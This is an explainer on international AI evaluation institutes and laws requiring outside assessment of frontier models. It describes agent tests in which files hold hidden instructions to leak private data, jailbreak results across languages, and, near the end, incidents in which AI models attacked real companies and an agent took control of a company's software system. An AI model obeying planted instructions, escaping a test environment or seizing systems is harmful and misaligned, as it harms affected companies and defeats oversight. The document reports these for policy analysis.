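The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, they agreed to work towards common approaches to safety research, testing and guidance.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network's new name is arguably more accurate, because its exercises had focused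 on measurement from the start.

The members don't all want the same things from the network. Britain stressed public trust and AI adoption in its announcement. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States aims, among other things, to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States is therefore unlikely to welcome China as a member.

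### The pilot: one model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They knew at least two of these were probably saturated, but they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about the model.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the British, American and Singaporean institutes all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The gap was too large to be chance, because the British and American error estimates were only about half a point. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the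 final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once they had corrected for these differences.

The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, is a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States spent longer on its prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but the American one better estimates what the model can do, while the British one better estimates how it performs for a user who puts little effort into the prompt.

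The American institute alone ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### The second exercise: safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts per language, and staff at the participating institutes reviewed the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but doesn't identify which model got which score. It also gives the size of both models as 20–30 billion parameters,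 which seems far too small for Mistral Large.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in at least one other language.

An AI judge also scored the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of them in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

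Translating a test can also change what it measures. Canada's reviewers, who worked on Cantonese, found that a prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer made sense under Canadian law. The copyright had expired there in 2016, so a model could fail the test for helping with something legal.

### The third exercise: agents

The network's largest exercise, published in July 2025, had two parts. Singapore led the first, in which two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were direct requests for help with fraud or theft of information. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

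*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These rates depend on both safety and competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused or because it couldn't use a tool, and incompetence could also make an agent look safer. On tasks involving sensitive information, one agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thinks this was because the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expects agents to become less safe in that language as their ability improves.

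AI judges were less reliable here than in the earlier exercise. The better of the two judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient.

AISI led the second part, on hacking, and Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests. They gave two open models 119 tasks, usually with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Most of these changes made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

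This doesn't contradict the pilot, where a fault in the method made correct answers count as wrong. In the hacking tests, the models solved so few of the harder tasks that there was little ability for a better set-up to reveal. The finding about budgets is also out of date, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 do benefit from a larger budget.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F did not, but their list of key findings reverses the two models.

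On the easier set of hacking tasks, the models solved 49% and 57% of them in some attempts but not others. This is a reason to be cautious about the first part of the exercise, where each result comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% also has a standard error of 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The published records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Both countries may have chosen to specialise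 in other work, and the records may not mention everything they did.

This division of labour may affect quality as well as fairness. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people best placed to notice errors in these languages had little power to correct them. Adan and colleagues can't show that this lack of power caused the errors, since AI models generally have less training text in these languages, which could also explain them.

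The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later exercise published by the network. Members have continued to work in pairs: Britain and the United States jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up, with one partner, to the third exercise. But the network as a whole appears to have published no joint tests for more than a year, during which agents became far more capable.

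### What the members have standardised

In 2026 the network concentrated on written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report enough detail for others to repeat the test and include estimates of uncertainty. The participants could not agree on how flexible a standard reporting template should be.

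The first full guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It deals with the main problem in the pilot by separating how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Under the guide, evaluators should always score every model the same way. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, but evaluators should record every change and its effect. They should also check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

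The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agent tests, red-teaming, propensity tests, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, among other things, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Decisions about the most capable models now depend largely on these omitted areas. Automated tests are still a sensible place to start, because new evaluators will probably use them first. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

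### The smaller national institutes

Most of the other institutes' published work on testing consists of contributions to the network.

| Country | Main work on testing |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran most of the language and agent tests, using the open-source toolkit Moonshot; wrote an essay on testing whole AI systems |
| Japan | Repeated the Japanese safeguard tests independently; reviewed answers in Japanese |
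| South Korea | Tested how model size and temperature affect agents' safety |
| Canada | Analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi; wrote an essay on what evaluators should disclose |
| France | Tried a different model and a different prompt for the AI judge; wrote an essay on priorities when resources are limited |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin safeguard tests; ran hacking tests; contributed to the 2026 guide |

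The network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without India's AI safety institute, and Singapore's institute analysed the Hindi results. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing research bodies and has not taken part in the joint exercises.

Only the British and American institutes appear to have published results from tests of unreleased frontier models. The others don't necessarily lack the skill, since developers decide who gets access and the leading developers are mostly American. The smaller institutes can still usefully test released models, particularly in languages that American developers test less thoroughly.

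### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, reviews published research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who work on it, and they do not run tests of their own.

The main advantage of international expert reviews is their breadth. The experts identified the "evaluation gap" by comparing many kinds of evidence, and no single test could have established it. But reviewers depend on what others have published, so they can't rerun a faulty test or see a result that a developer has kept secret. Because the reviews are periodic, governments also can't use them to judge whether a model due for release next week is dangerous.

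### What a shared testing body would need

A body that tested models for many governments would first need common protocols. The 2026 guide provides these for the simplest tests. The pilot's participants suggested going further by registering the method before a test begins and agreeing on how to report negative results.

Governments would also have to recognise one another's results. This could save developers from repeating similar tests for each country and reduce the number of people who need access to an unreleased model. However, the pilot suggests that a government should not accept a foreign score without the code and transcripts behind it. The American threshold for dangerous cyber abilities is classified, so even a close ally might not be able to check how a model compares with it.

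Secure access is the hardest requirement to meet. The dispute over AISI's access in autumn 2026 showed that even the network's coordinator can't count on it. A body with ten or more governments behind it would worry developers and American officials more than AISI does. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own servers. Adan and colleagues also want each participant to have direct access to models under written, multi-year terms, and the right to publish separately. These conditions would make the results more independent, but developers would have to trust more people.

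Keeping several national institutes might be better than replacing them with one body. Singapore's low score in the pilot was noticed because two other teams had run the same test. A single laboratory could have published 89.9% without noticing the problem. Several institutes that share their evidence and regularly repeat one another's tests could get most of the benefits of a shared body while keeping that check.

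### The G20 and the United States and China

Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 will show how much governments want to cooperate on testing. The G20 includes eight of the ten network members, along with China and India, so an agreement there could reach well beyond the network. Long-term funding for institutes in poorer countries, or a promise not to block allied institutes from testing new models, would be much better evidence of commitment than a general statement in favour of trustworthy AI, which would require almost nothing of G20 members.

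The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel is easier to agree on than joint testing because neither government has to show the other its models or tests.

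The two countries could start with something like the 2024 pilot. Each could run the same public benchmark on a model that anyone can download and compare transcripts with the other. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn whether their measurements agree before they had to rely on them in a dispute.

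## What do laws require, and would compulsory assessment work?

Private evaluators and government institutes depend on developers for early access to new models because the law rarely entitles them to it. No law now in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to let an outsider test a general-purpose AI model before release. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but the developers can use their own staff. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits, which will mainly check whether companies follow their own safety rules.

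### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to document that testing. The article doesn't specify who must do the testing. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty by itself, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

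Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to testing it internally. The developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model already accepted as safe, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

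Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Press accounts disagree about whether the EU requires outside evaluation because some describe the AI Act and others describe the Code. NPR reported that the AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, and it is correct that the Act doesn't require it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) wrote in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code requires independent assessment in some cases, which is true for developers that have signed it.

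Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

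Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office therefore has a legal right to test models. But this is a power to investigate, not a routine check before each release. It has existed for only four months, too short a time to judge how well the AI Office will use it.

### Illinois and California

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and the bill had become law by July. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

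The audit probably covers only compliance with the law's framework requirements. Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both describe it this way, and Skadden's account is consistent with theirs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it more broadly, as "examining model risks and mitigations". Each company writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, but would not necessarily repeat them.

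The law also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it requires the developer to publish a summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Lawyers may have to decide whether a commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, which could reveal unrecorded problems. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so its effect depends heavily on how active that office is.

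California plans to approve assessors but doesn't require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors recognised by the state as competent. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

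SB 813 changed a great deal before it passed. The spring 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified product, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Another version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This is an improvement, because a certificate that could protect developers in court would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

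The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. CNBC points out that the moves towards outside evaluation have not settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to.

### How a licensed verifier would work

The most detailed plan for compulsory assessment is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether those frameworks and safeguards are good enough. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it had more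 than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The process would have seven steps:

1. Licence: a would-be IVO submits its methods, staff qualifications and plans for correcting problems to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To grant a licence, the official must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
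2. Hiring: the developer hires a licensed IVO. This duty starts one year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client.
3. Access: the IVO can see unredacted records and systems and speak to staff, including about models that the company uses only internally. The developer can impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must report any important limit on its access.
4. Report: at least every six months, the IVO sends its findings to the government and the developer at the same time.
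5. Response: the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the findings. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.
6. Warning: if new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.
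7. Review: the government can order another assessment to check the first one. It must revoke the licence of an IVO that misled it, lost its independence or approved models whose safeguards proved inadequate. An IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and the developer failed to act.

A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill would greatly strengthen assessors' position. OpenAI was able to decide what METR and Redwood Research published about the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would let federal officials read the full report and review excessive redactions.

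The bill's definition of adequate safety would be very hard to apply. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in certain ways. An IVO would have to estimate how likely such a disaster is, which current tests can't show because they mainly measure what a model is able to do. The expected benefits are just as uncertain, and an optimistic estimate of them could justify almost any risk.

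The threat of losing a licence would also be a weak check if IVOs lost them only after disasters. Suppose a careless IVO approved a company that had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There would be an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and the IVO would seem reliable all that time. The government's power to repeat an assessment is therefore more important than its power to punish an IVO after a disaster. Repeat assessments would resemble the surprise back-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial, although the bill doesn't require officials to do them regularly.

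The bill would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, one lawsuit could ruin a small nonprofit, and few organisations might apply for a licence. But the protection would also remove the usual penalty for negligence, so the government would have to supervise IVOs more closely.

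### Who should pay

A law can make assessment compulsory and still leave the assessor dependent on the company it assesses.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees from the developer | The developer | The assessor has a financial reason to please its client |
| A shared industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers could influence the fund together or stop contributing |
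| Government budget | A public agency | Budgets may be too small, and politicians may interfere |
| Federally funded research centres | The government department that sponsors the centre | The centres may be reluctant to challenge their sponsor |

California's law and Anthropic's agreement with Accenture allow direct fees. The *FRONTIER Act* allows them for compliance audits and leaves most funding rules for IVOs to later regulations. Direct fees are easy to collect and grow with the amount of work. Banning payment for particular results prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor can still expect a lenient report to bring in more business.

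Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them between companies. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10–50 million per company, enough to pay for an audit at the third of the four AI Assurance Levels. One reason to put an independent body in charge is that competitors that pool their money can run into antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but the forum is the developers' own association, so its members would need to give up control early.

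Government funding removes the commercial conflict of interest, but there may not be enough of it. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in its six-day investigation. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million, more than the entire yearly budget of CAISI, the American testing institute. Most assessments would use much less computing power, but auditing a single company could still quickly exhaust a small agency's budget. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that results will be published, as CAISI stopped publishing without explanation.

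The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres for classified cyber tests, and these centres don't depend on developers' money either. But a general system of AI assessment would also need experts in biology and in how models behave, so the centres could probably do only part of the work.

A compulsory fee paid to the government might work better than any of these alone. The *FRONTIER Act* would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend the fee to cover assessments and let a public body assign the assessors. This arrangement would be the closest to the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Political influence would remain a danger, so the law would also need to guarantee that the assessments are published.

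### Would a legal duty change the balance of power?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that only legal mandates would change the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and that the law should specify how extensive an evaluation must be. The evidence largely supports him. SecureBio got four working days with GPT-6 Astra, and AISI lost access to a new Claude model despite being a government body. Voluntary access has produced valuable findings, but a company can withdraw it when an evaluator most needs it.

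Companies would keep some power even if assessors had a right of access. The *FRONTIER Act* does not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report, though regulations could. The bill also doesn't guarantee a minimum period for testing before each release. Continuous access would help, because an assessor could prepare while the model was still in training.

Supporters also expect that requiring audits by law would create a profession of AI evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". If companies had to buy audits every year, demand would be steady, and universities and firms could train people to meet it. The sector has already grown quickly through donations and investment, so a mandate isn't the only way to expand it. But donations can stop, and a donor may care about only some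 kinds of risk.

The shortage of assessors is a serious problem in the meantime. If seven developers each needed four teams of six people, for biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and internal controls, the assessments would take 168 people, more than three times METR's staff. The bill would let an IVO subcontract work to specialists, so a large firm could manage an assessment while SecureBio tested the biology. The bill would also delay the duty until a licensed IVO has room for a client. However, one such IVO would be enough to start the countdown for every very large developer, and a year later they might all be competing for the same few experts.

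### Would licensed assessors become rubber stamps?

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO idea and helped draft the bill, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He thinks government oversight would prevent this. Fathom argues that competing IVOs could keep improving their methods, while the government would remove those whose work failed.

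The Gujarat trial is a good reason to doubt that licensing would be enough, because the auditors who filed false readings had official certificates. Competition could make the problem worse in AI. An honest choice of harness can greatly change a score, so developers who choose among licensed IVOs can pick the one whose methods suit them best.

The bill has some protections that the old Gujarat system lacked. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer and could have someone reproduce the findings. If Congress added random assignment and regular checks, the risk of rubber-stamping would be much lower. Without them, a mandate could do little more for the public than make the present arrangements look official.

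### Can audits begin before the tests are reliable?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called SB 813 premature in a letter to the bill's author, arguing that auditing methods are still developing and that the state might favour particular methods too early. It also complained that the bill did not require assessors to have a minimum level of experience or independent proof that their methods work. These are fair criticisms, since a state-approved assessor could use a poor test and customers might trust the result because of the approval.

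Audits of process, which examine what a company did, need not wait for model tests to mature. Even without an accurate estimate of how dangerous a model is, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, recorded and fixed the failures, and showed the results to the people who approved the release.

The accidents of 2026 show how useful such checks could be. Before Anthropic's models attacked real companies, an auditor could have asked whether anyone had confirmed that the test environment was cut off from the internet. An auditor could also have asked what OpenAI had done to stop agents from communicating after one of them took control of the company's software system in June. The auditor might still have missed the problems, but auditors in other industries know how to investigate ordinary engineering and management questions like these.

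A company could get a good report from a process audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it perfectly. Illinois requires developers to publish important changes to their frameworks with a justification, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens its promises. The audit report should also state plainly that compliance with a framework doesn't prove that a model is safe.

The alliance prefers impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies carry out themselves. These can improve safety, but they don't give outsiders a reason to believe a company's account of its own work. Process audits could also check these assessments and programmes.

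An IVO's judgement about whether safeguards are good enough is harder to defend at present. A sensible law could start with process audits and require assessors to publish their model tests with clear statements of uncertainty. Regulators could then attach stricter consequences to particular tests as they proved reliable. If there were a clear demonstration of danger, such as a break-in to a real system, regulators could act on it without waiting for the tests to improve.

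### Are companies shaping the rules they support?

AI companies have influenced these proposals, though how much is hard to measure. Anthropic backed both California bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, about two weeks after its trade group had written to oppose SB 813. In that letter, the group welcomed changes made on 24 August, which removed a proposed state commission and made clear that nobody had to hire an IVO. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described an earlier version in which the commission would write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The companies supported a law that requires very little of them, but this doesn't prove that they weakened it.

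OpenAI has also told a sponsor of the *FRONTIER Act* that it supports the bill's plan for IVOs, even though that plan would impose much heavier duties on the company. Its support could reflect a wish for oversight, a preference for one national rule, or both. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas including outside audits and verification. It would probably block the Illinois audit law, although the bill's own compliance audit would serve much the same purpose.

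That part of the bill may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also require audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

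Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Trahan's version would leave stricter state laws in place, so companies that support it would give up the protection from state rules that the original bill offered.
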